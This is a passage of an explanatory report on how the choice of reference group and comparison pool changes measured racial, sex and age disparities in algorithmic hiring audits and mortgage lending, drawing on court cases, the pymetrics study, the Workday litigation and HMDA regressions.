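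The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who fears liability will be tempted to choose its requirements, or its employees, by race. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Office regards this as racial discrimination that the law encouraged, and reasons that the government cannot pressure employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government to practise directly.

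The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. It makes three changes:

- Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the law would presume that tests and other requirements are related to the job.
- Challengers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
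- Challengers would also need evidence of an available alternative that is equally effective and causes less disparity.

Under this standard, a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 would usually be lawful if its criteria had any plausible connection to the job. The opinion also rejects the Guidelines' rules for validating a test, or showing that it is related to the job. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the opinion calls the validation process "incomprehensible" and far more than Title VII requires.

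Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, who have both chaired the EEOC, joined other past leaders of the agency in a reply on 1 July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarised in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited not only intentional discrimination but also practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that presuming job-relatedness contradicts the statute, and that the opinion offers no evidence that disparate impact law pressures employers to decide by race. They also call disparate impact law one of the few legal safeguards that make employers examine automated decision systems for unjustified barriers.

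The two sides read *Ricci* differently. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact suit. The former leaders say that the majority resolved the conflict between the two parts of Title VII with this standard, and that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion relies instead on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The Office replies, in effect, that New Haven acted on an unfounded fear of losing such a suit, so the pressure exists whatever courts eventually decide.

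Some pressure probably does exist. Wright and colleagues write that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for the four-fifths threshold. But an employer can raise a low ratio without considering any applicant's race, for example by dropping a requirement that doesn't predict performance, such as the diploma rule in *Griggs*. Neither side's argument establishes how often employers do this rather than favour a group.

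The opinion does not bind courts. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* explains that it cannot protect employers from private suits or from states that enforce their own disparate impact laws. But the opinion has already affected federal hiring. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations on 31 July but told agencies that their selection procedures must still be job-related.

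The EEOC sent its own proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review in October (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Its published agenda projected a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027, but none had been reported by early December. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has said the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. Local Law 144 has its own definition of the impact ratio, so New York's audits would continue as before. But the EEOC's rule of thumb would no longer support treating a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

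The EEOC is also trying to end the EEO-1 report, and ending it would affect the city's law more directly. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to file the report every year. In July 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose abolishing it. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports their reasons: the data is unnecessary for enforcing discrimination law, the burden outweighs the benefit, and collecting it may itself encourage discrimination. The EEOC (2026) took comments until 24 August but had not announced a final rule by early December.

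Local Law 144 defines its racial categories as those that employers must report on the EEO-1. If the proposal to end that report takes effect, the city may have to decide whether the old categories still apply or write its own list. The audits don't use EEO-1 data, which covers employees rather than applicants. But the law firm Seyfarth notes that the proposal would also end related record-keeping requirements. If employers respond by no longer asking applicants for their race and sex, future audits will have even more missing data.

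## Hiring records, and which applicants are compared together

Local Law 144 lets auditors pool applicants to different jobs, and even to different employers, before calculating selection rates. Pooling can hide a disparity that exists in every job. For example, if a tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, the pooled selection rates may show no disparity even when there is one within each job.

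| | White | Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 50 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 60 of 150 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |

The tool selects Black applicants at a lower rate for both jobs. The pooled rates are equal only because three-quarters of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which is easier to get. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears in each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. White applicants are the reference group in every row, so the difference between the pooled and per-job results comes entirely from the comparison pool.

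An auditor can also use the Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines results across jobs without pooling the applicants. For each job, the auditor calculates how many Black applicants the tool would have selected on average if selection were unrelated to race, then subtracts the number it did select. The tool selected 65% of all warehouse applicants, so the expected number is 97.5 of the 150 Black applicants, but it selected 90. It selected 35% of all finance applicants, so the expected number is 17.5 of the 50 Black applicants, but it selected 10. The total shortfall is 15 people, about 3.6 times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The test is useful when an employer has many jobs with few applicants each, but it can miss disparities that run in opposite directions, because a shortfall in one job cancels a surplus in another.

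### 1,746 positions at 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling applicants hid disparities in the records of pymetrics, a hiring-software company. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees, and the model labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The company supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

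On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the others as rejected, because an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at people the software didn't recommend. They did not have the employers' final decisions.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction |
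|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule when all the applications are pooled. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion from aggregate figures. But the EEOC's Guidelines apply to one employer's selections for one job, so Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately.

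A position shows adverse impact in their analysis if it meets two conditions. The group's impact ratio against the position's highest-rate group must be below 0.8, and the gap must be statistically significant. For a focal group with rate $r_g$ and $n_g$ applicants, and a reference group with rate $r_h$ and $n_h$ applicants, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{r_h - r_g}{\sqrt{v/n_g + v/n_h}}$$

where $v = p(1-p)$ and $p$ is the two groups' combined selection rate. The gap is significant if $z$ is at least 1.96. In the warehouse example, $p$ is 0.65 and $z$ is 2.6, so the job meets both conditions.

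Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. This excluded about half of the 1,746 positions, so the 10.6% for Black applicants is 82 of the 772 positions tested. Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black people, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the 47 positions with adverse impact received 15% of applications.

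If the models had recommended Black applicants to those 82 positions at the highest group's rate, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have advanced, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, it would have been 29,320 more of 115,317, a gap of 25 points.

The published figures suggest that the pooled and separate results differ because pooling averages a large disparity in some positions with small ones elsewhere. This is enough to keep the pooled ratio above 0.8, even if no position favours Black applicants. A 29-point gap in 26% of applications comes to about 7.5 points when spread over all of them, and the pooled gap between Black and White applicants is 5.8 points. Pooling by occupation had a similar effect, with the overall ratio for Black or Asian applicants falling below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield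 Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives a more complicated explanation, with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out.

The group with the highest rate also varied by position. White applicants' average ratio was 0.96, but it would have been 1 if they had always been that group. Before correction for multiple tests, 17 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, and four still did afterwards. An auditor who used White applicants as a fixed reference group would have missed all 17 and, in those positions, would have compared everyone else with an unusually low rate.

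Dividing applicants by sex as well as race made the disparities look larger. Of the applications from Black women, 44% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35%. Part of the increase from 26%, the figure when applicants were divided by race alone, probably comes from choosing the reference group from among more groups.

### Could chance explain the gaps?

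Thousands of small tests will produce some significant gaps by chance. Even if the models treated the four groups identically in every position, a group would have about a 2.5% chance of falling significantly below each of the other three. Chance would therefore produce a significant gap against that group in at most about 7.5% of positions, and fewer would also have a ratio below 0.8. The uncorrected figures for Hispanic and White applicants are within that limit, and the Asian figure is slightly above it. The figure for Black applicants, 17.6%, is more than twice the limit.

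Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions. That limit is probably too low, because they used the group with the highest rate as each position's reference group. With three possible reference groups, the p-values could be up to three times too small. The limit would then rise to about 15%, or 12 of the 82 positions, and most of the findings would still stand.

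The results for Hispanic applicants are further evidence against chance as the explanation for the adverse impact on Black applicants. The two groups submitted similar numbers of applications per tested position, so chance should have affected both about equally. But after correction, adverse impact was 13 times as common against Black applicants as against Hispanic applicants.

The 82 positions are not independent findings, because the dataset has only 555 models for 1,746 positions and one model with a disparity could account for several of them. Black applicants may also have faced disparities in the other 690 positions. For example, if a model recommends 18 of 30 White applicants and 6 of 15 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.67 but $z$ is only 1.3, so the position does not count as showing adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected results may matter just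 as much to the EEOC, which can choose which employers to investigate.

### Who is missing from the records

About 60% of the applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their results underestimates, because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race or test positions with too few applicants of known race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who didn't report their race performed differently from those who did. Some employers didn't let pymetrics ask about race at all, which removes their positions from the analysis but doesn't bias the ratios for other positions.

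The pool is also international. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States and 7% in India, while 54% have no country recorded. US employment law would not cover many of these jobs. If a position drew Asian applicants mostly from India and White applicants mostly from Britain, the gap between the two groups could partly reflect differences between the countries.

The records also show that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, a harm that group comparisons cannot measure. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. The excess is not surprising, because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days and sometimes used the same model for different employers.

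### An earlier audit of pymetrics

An independent audit of pymetrics in 2020 had been much more favourable. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the company's source code and the records of seven completed models. They confirmed that the code tested each model against the four-fifths rule and did not use race or sex as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the training data, and failed. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and four of its employees co-wrote the paper. But the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

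The two teams used different comparison pools. The test that Wilson and colleagues checked used a "bias group" of typically more than 10,000 past players, with equal proportions from each demographic group. Bommasani and colleagues used the people who applied for each position. Both teams divided by the highest group's rate, so the reference group does not explain why their conclusions differ.

A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose its ratio for Black players in the bias group is 0.85. The Black and White people who apply to a particular bank may differ from past players in ways that affect their scores, so the ratio among them could be 0.75. A large, balanced test group makes the first result more precise, but it cannot show how the model will score a different set of people. Raghavan and Kim's warning about developers who adjust a model to meet the four-fifths threshold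 also applies here.

Wilson and colleagues limited their audit to pymetrics's testing before deployment, and agreed in advance not to examine intersectional groups or the company's annual checks on real applicants. Their finding that pymetrics ran the test it described is compatible with the later finding of adverse impact.

### The qualified labour pool

Courts have their own rules about whom to compare. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a school district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Over two school years, the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black (3.7%). The trial court had compared the district's teachers with its pupils, very few of whom were Black. The Supreme Court said the teachers should instead be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, but the parties disagreed about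 which areas that market covered.

| Labour market | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires out of 405 | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis | 15.4% | 62 | More than 6 |
| St. Louis County only | 5.7% | 23 | Less than 2 |

The comparison was strong evidence of discrimination when the labor market included the city, but not when the city was left out. The district argued that including the city distorted the benchmark because the city had been trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which market was appropriate.

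*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned salmon canneries in Alaska, where most workers on the canning lines were nonwhite and most workers in the better-paid jobs were white. A lower court had treated this difference as evidence of disparate impact. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because many of the better-paid jobs required skills that cannery workers did not necessarily have. It held that the people in those jobs should be compared with the qualified people in the labour market for them, or with qualified applicants if labour market figures were unavailable. In 1991 Congress overrode the decision's rules on how employers justify a practice, but left in place its rule on which groups to compare.

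Under *Wards Cove*, an employer could ask an auditor to remove applicants who lack a necessary qualification, such as a nursing licence. If one group had a larger share of unqualified applicants than another, its ratio would rise. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on qualifications, so they could not make this adjustment. An employer cannot sensibly use the tool's own scores to decide who is qualified, because the dispute is about whether those scores measure ability to do the job. If it did, everyone left in the pool would have passed, and the disparity would disappear by definition.

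An employer might also argue that a good result in one job makes up for a bad one in another. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A written test had screened out a disproportionate number of Black candidates, but the employer then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The Court held that Title VII protects individuals, so fair treatment of a group overall does not excuse a barrier that some of its members faced. By the same reasoning, favorable results for a group's warehouse applicants would not excuse a barrier faced by its finance applicants.

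### Where to divide applicants by age

Age has no natural categories, so an auditor has to choose where to divide the groups. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the obvious comparison is with everyone younger. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants under 40, 130 of 200 in their forties, and 70 of 200 aged 50 and over. The selection rate for applicants aged 40 and over is 50%, the same as for younger applicants, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the auditor compares applicants aged 50 and over with everyone under 50, the impact ratio is 0.61.

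In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit allowed the second kind of comparison. The company had dismissed about 100 workers in 2009, and several of them argued that the cuts fell disproportionately on workers aged 50 and over. The court reasoned that the Act forbids discrimination because of age, which is different from discrimination against everyone over 40 as a group. An employer that favours people in their forties can harm older workers because of their age. Three other federal appeals courts had rejected similar claims.

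One objection to *Karlo* is that workers who can choose any age threshold may search for one that shows a disparity. The workers' expert had tested several thresholds without correcting for multiple tests, and the trial judge excluded his statistics partly for that reason. The Third Circuit told the judge to reconsider. Choosing the threshold before seeing the results would avoid the problem. So would a test that uses each person's exact age, though a test that fits a single trend across all ages could miss a disparity that begins only at 50.

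Unlike under the four-fifths rule, younger people are always the reference group in these cases, even if their selection rate is lower. This is because the Supreme Court decided in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004) that the Act does not prevent employers from favouring older workers over younger ones.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to manage applications, involves both applicant pools and age groups. Derek Mobley alleges that its recommendation system discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers almost always rejected them without an interview. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim (*Order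 Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*).

Workday had customers in many industries, and each could configure the software differently. The court still found the applicants similar enough to proceed together at that stage. According to *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, a summary by the law firm Akin, the court relied on the allegation that they had all faced the same policy, Workday's use of its system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Whether that policy had a disparate impact on people over 40 was a question common to the group.

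Workday also argued that the Act lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports. The trial judge, Rita Lin, let the claim go ahead, and in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence its software scored most of the people who joined, and that employers made the decisions. It argues that the court would have to decide job by job whether Workday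 acted as an employer's agent.

That argument concerns legal responsibility, but accepting it could also affect the statistics. Separating the positions revealed disparities in the pymetrics data because many positions had enough applicants to test. If a court required separate proof for every job, people who applied for jobs with few applicants could be left with no usable evidence. The Mantel–Haenszel test could combine such jobs while comparing each applicant only with others who applied for the same job.

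Workday says that the data it handed over contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Without ages, neither side can yet compute a selection rate for applicants over 40, or check whether a boundary at 50 would give a different answer.

Workday instead points to applicants' accounts, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections whichever software the employer used. A useful comparison would need selection rates by age for all applicants at both sets of employers. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

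## Loan records and the white control group

Bank examiners in the United States choose the reference group before they open a loan file, whereas an employer applying the four-fifths rule cannot know its reference group until it has computed the selection rates. The examiners' manual is the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and four other federal agencies issued jointly. The agencies use "prohibited basis group" to mean applicants who share a characteristic that lenders may not consider, and "control group" to mean the applicants whose treatment serves as the benchmark.

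Two statutes list the prohibited characteristics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers every kind of credit, and its list includes race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans and adds disability and having children. Neither statute specifies a control group, and the examiners choose one for each "focal point", a combination of loan product, market, decision centre, period and pair of groups. The manual's examples compare a minority couple with a non-minority couple, and four women with 19 men.

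Lenders that monitor their own approval rates usually fix three reference groups: non-Hispanic White applicants for race and ethnicity, men for sex, and applicants under 62 for age. Much of this comes from the history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 largely because lenders were refusing credit to women, and extended to race and age two years later. Lenders also use White applicants because they are usually the largest group, so their approval rate has little sampling error, and because keeping the same reference group lets a lender compare one year with the next. The age of 62 comes from Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, which lets lenders favour applicants aged 62 and over but not count their age against them.

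As in hiring, a fixed reference group can hide discrimination against its own members. The manual describes a lender that set a credit card limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for anyone older. This was illegal because the Act, unlike the employment statute, protects applicants of any age who are old enough to sign a contract. An auditor who compared applicants over 62 with everyone younger would find the older group doing well and might not check for discrimination against younger applicants.

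### Comparing one file with another

Hiring auditors compare rates, but in a basic lending examination, the examiner compares individual applicants. The examiner draws one sample of denied applicants from the prohibited basis group and one of approved applicants from the control group, then sets aside everyone who was clearly qualified or clearly unqualified. The agencies have found that discrimination is more likely among the marginal applicants who remain, because a loan officer has more discretion over them and can help some of them qualify.

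For each reason for denial, the examiner ranks the denied applicants, and the one who came closest to qualifying becomes the benchmark. The approval of any control group applicant who was no better qualified than the benchmark is an "overlap approval", which the lender has to explain.

The examiner must also adjust for help that only one applicant received. In the manual's example, a lender counted a control group applicant's overtime pay, which lowered his ratio of debt payments to income to 42%, and approved him. It denied a prohibited basis applicant with a ratio of 46%, though counting his overtime would have lowered it to 41%. The examiner should use 41%, which makes the approval an overlap. An auditor who took the ratios from the lender's database would conclude that the lender approved the stronger applicant.

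An overlap can also arise without any bias. Suppose an underwriter decides marginal cases carelessly, approving about half of them whatever the applicant's race. Some denied Black applicants will be better qualified than some approved White applicants, and the reverse will be just as common. An examiner who samples only Black denials and White approvals will miss the reverse cases. Counting the overlaps between White denials and Black approvals as well would show whether the errors favour either group.

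The method needs enough files, so examiners generally don't look for racial discrimination in underwriting at a centre with fewer than five denials in the relevant group. The agencies make an exception for extreme patterns, such as a lender that approved almost all of 100 control group applicants but none of the four in the other group. An agency may require a statistical analysis instead for large mortgage lenders and credit-scoring systems.

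### Approval ratios in 2024

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most lenders to report the outcome of each mortgage application. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) uses these records to calculate denial rates for people buying a home to live in. Its figures stop at 2024, although the FFIEC, a council of federal banking regulators, released the 2025 records in June 2026. The approval rates below are the share of applications that ended in a loan, excluding those that applicants withdrew or did not take up.

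| Group | Denied | Approved | Ratio to White rate | Ratio to highest rate (Asian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10.1% | 89.9% | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| White | 12.1% | 87.9% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pacific Islander | 18.6% | 81.4% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Hispanic | 21.0% | 79.0% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Black | 27.2% | 72.8% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Native American | 30.2% | 69.8% | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Changing the reference from White to Asian applicants lowers every approval-rate ratio by about 2%, and no group crosses the 0.8 threshold that some lenders borrow from employment law. Counting denials instead of approvals changes the ratios far more. Lenders denied Black applicants 2.2 times as often as White applicants and 2.7 times as often as Asian applicants.

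The two ratios also show opposite trends in the disparity from 2008 to 2024. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, compiled denial rates for all loan purposes in *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025). Lenders denied 49.4% of Black applicants and 26.6% of White applicants in 2008, and 27.4% and 14.0% in 2024. The approval ratio therefore rose from 0.69 to 0.84, while the denial ratio rose from 1.86 to 1.96. Scanlan described this pattern, in which a general fall in rejections improves one ratio and worsens the other.

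Asian applicants do not always have the highest approval rate. *FFIEC Publishes 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending*, from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, gives the official denial rates for conventional loans (those without government insurance) on site-built homes: 5.8% for White applicants, 9.0% for Asian applicants, 12.0% for Hispanic White applicants and 16.6% for Black applicants. White applicants have the highest approval rate in this pool. The Asian approval rate is 0.97 times the White rate, and the Black approval rate is 0.89 times the White rate.

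Manufactured homes probably explain part of the reversal. García and Garriga show denial rates above 60% for manufactured-home loans, compared with about 10% for site-built homes. Applications for manufactured-home loans are most common in rural areas with few minority residents, so removing them from the data would raise the White approval rate more than the Asian one.

The way an auditor counts withdrawn applications can also change the reference group. In 2024, applicants withdrew 19.1% of Asian applications and 14.6% of White ones before the lender decided. If withdrawals count as failures, roughly 73% of Asian and 75% of White applications succeeded, and White applicants again become the reference under the highest-rate rule. Some people withdraw because another lender made a better offer, so this isn't obviously the right way to count. But leaving out every unfinished application can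 hide a problem. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than White borrowers to have an incomplete application, and the examiners' manual treats help with completing an application as part of how a lender treats people.

The choice of pool can halve even the overall denial rate. Richardson (2026), in *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, puts the rate for home purchases in 2025 at about 7%, while García and Garriga's figure for 2024 is 15.1%. Adding withdrawn and unaccepted applications to the denominator would lower it to 12.2%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Richardson's focus on site-built homes.

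### Similarly situated applicants

A lender can answer a low approval ratio by saying that the groups differ in income, debts and credit history. The legal term for people who are alike in the relevant respects is "similarly situated". An examiner finds such people by matching files, and a statistician does it with a regression. In a simple version,

$$\text{denied}_i = a + b_1\,\text{Black}_i + b_2\,\text{Hispanic}_i + b_3\,\text{Asian}_i + c\,x_i + e_i$$

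The left side is 1 if the lender denied applicant $i$ and 0 otherwise. $\text{Black}_i$ is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for anyone else, $x_i$ contains the control variables, such as income, and $e_i$ is whatever the equation doesn't capture. The equation has no term for White applicants, which makes them the reference group. The coefficient $b_1$ estimates how much more often lenders deny Black applicants than White applicants with the same values of $x$.

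García and Garriga ran this kind of regression on about 2.8 million applications from 2024. The table shows the gaps they found, in percentage points. The last column is the Black coefficient minus the Asian one, which makes Asian applicants the reference group.

| Controls | Black–White | Hispanic–White | Asian–White | Black–Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 8.5 | −2.0 | 16.6 |
| Income and loan amount | 12.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
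| Those and loan type | 13.9 | 8.3 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Those and debt-to-income ratio | 11.1 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Income, loan amount, loan type and lender | 7.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 5.7 |

Lenders denied Asian applicants less often than White applicants before controls, but more often with any of these sets of controls. Asian applicants had a median income of $146,000, against $105,000 for White applicants, and the regression removes that advantage by comparing people with equal incomes and loan amounts. Asian applicants are therefore the best-placed group in the raw data but not among similar applicants. An auditor who used the highest-rate rule would have to decide which comparison determines the reference group. Switching the reference from White to Asian applicants widens the gap for Black applicants by 2 points before controls and narrows it by 2 points in the last row.

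García and Garriga describe the 7.8-point gap as a comparison of applicants with identical debt-to-income ratios. But their results table doesn't list debt-to-income ratio as a control for that calculation, so differences in debt may account for some of the gap.

### Which controls are legitimate?

Omitting a factor that lenders properly consider makes the gap look too large if the focal group does worse on that factor. But adding a control can hide discrimination, and three of the controls in the table could do so.

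Comparing applicants at the same lender reduces the Black–White gap from 13.9 to 7.8 points, because Black applicants more often apply to lenders with high denial rates. If applicants chose those lenders freely, no lender is responsible for the part of the gap that this comparison removes. But the examiners' manual lists steering as a risk, for example when a bank refers minority applicants to a subsidiary that offers worse loans. A regression that compares applicants only within each company would miss this.

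Controlling for loan type raises the same difficulty. In 2024, 36% of Black applicants and 15% of White applicants sought loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which are available to people with smaller down payments and weaker credit. The control is reasonable if these applicants wanted that kind of loan, but it hides the harm if a loan officer pushed them towards it.

A loan officer's help can change the debt-to-income ratio, as the overtime example shows, even though the ratio looks more objective. A lender that documents White applicants' income more thoroughly will give them better ratios, and a regression will then treat those ratios as a legitimate reason for approving the applicants.

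Which controls belong in the regression also depends on the kind of discrimination at issue. Disparate treatment means handling similar applicants differently because of race or another prohibited characteristic. An auditor testing for it should control for any neutral factor the lender used, even a foolish one, because applying a foolish rule equally to everyone isn't disparate treatment. Disparate impact concerns whether the neutral factor is justified. The manual gives the example of a lender that requires a minimum loan of $60,000. If the auditor compared only people who sought at least that much, the comparison would leave out the applicants whom the rule excluded.

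### The missing credit scores

In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published a regression analysis of more than two million conventional home-purchase loan applications from 2019. Holding 17 factors constant, its reporters found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar White applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants.

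The Financial Times later analyzed 39.5 million applications and found that lenders were 2.1 times as likely to deny Black applicants as White applicants with similar profiles, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Racial Gaps In Mortgage Denials Persist Despite Industry Progress*.

Studies of this kind rely on the public records, from which the government removes credit scores. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* reports that banks and credit unions have criticised studies of pre-2018 records for a similar reason, saying the data lacked the detail needed to establish bias.

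The objection still applies to the newer public records. García and Garriga calculated that the missing factors would account for the whole Black–White gap if they were about a third as influential as income, debts and the other observed factors, and they consider this plausible for credit scores. This shows only that such an explanation is possible, and testing it requires the scores themselves.

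In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), three economists in the Federal Reserve system, used the confidential version of the federal records for 2018 and 2019, a period that includes the year The Markup studied. Their sample of almost 9 million applications included refinancing and excluded very large loans. The records also included the recommendation of the automated underwriting system, software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration that assesses an application without using race or neighbourhood. Lenders consult the recommendation but need not follow it.

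| Comparison with White applicants | Black gap | Hispanic gap |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Full set of controls | 2 points | 1 point |

The full set of controls compared applicants at the same lender, in the same county and month, with similar credit scores, debts, down payments, incomes and loan amounts. The remaining gap for Asian applicants was 1.4 points. The average credit score for Black applicants was over 40 points below the average for White applicants. National Mortgage Professional reports that an FDIC economist who could also see credit scores found similar gaps of 2 to 3 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

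Lenders denied about 8% of White applicants in Bhutta and colleagues' data, so a gap of 2 points means they were about 25% more likely to deny a similar Black applicant. In the same terms, García and Garriga's within-lender gap is 67%. Some of the difference reflects different years and loan types, but the comparison supports the industry's objection, since the public records appear to exaggerate the gap between similar applicants.

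Bhutta and colleagues think that the remaining 2-point gap overstates disparate treatment. Even with all the economists' other controls, the automated systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants for approval. Since these systems don't use race, Black applicants must on average have been weaker on something the economists could not observe, such as cash reserves. Bhutta and colleagues then measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by how often it denied White applicants with given characteristics. Stricter lenders had larger racial gaps, and the least strict had gaps close to zero, as one would expect if strict lenders apply tough standards to the unobserved factors.

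Discrimination could produce the same pattern. If every lender denied Black applicants 25% more often than similar White applicants, the gap would be 1 percentage point at a lender that denied 4% of White applicants and 4 points at one that denied 16%. Bhutta and colleagues also found that the stricter lenders' loans performed better than observable factors predicted, which suggests that their standards detected real risk but doesn't show that they applied those standards equally.

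Munnell and colleagues (1996) found a gap of about 8 points in comparably detailed data from the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall since then to better compliance with the law. They confine their conclusion to disparate treatment in the decision to approve or deny. Lenders often set stricter standards than the automated systems recommend, and Bhutta and colleagues warn that these stricter standards may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the risk of default. They also found signs that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service, such as closing loans late.

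### The decomposition problem

A regression with a single coefficient for race assumes that lenders reward creditworthiness equally in every group. Suppose they don't. Let $x$ be a score for creditworthiness, and suppose a lender's decisions follow these two rules:

$$\text{White approval rate} = 0.30 + 0.10x \qquad \text{Black approval rate} = 0.25 + 0.08x$$

White applicants score 4 on average and Black applicants score 3. The lender approves 70% of White applicants and 49% of Black applicants, a gap of 21 percentage points. How much of the gap comes from the difference in scores, and how much from the difference in rules?

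Economists split the gap between two groups with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which applies one group's rule to both. They call the part of the gap that remains "explained" by the scores and the rest "unexplained".

| Rule taken as the standard | White applicants under it | Black applicants under it | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White rule | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 11 points |
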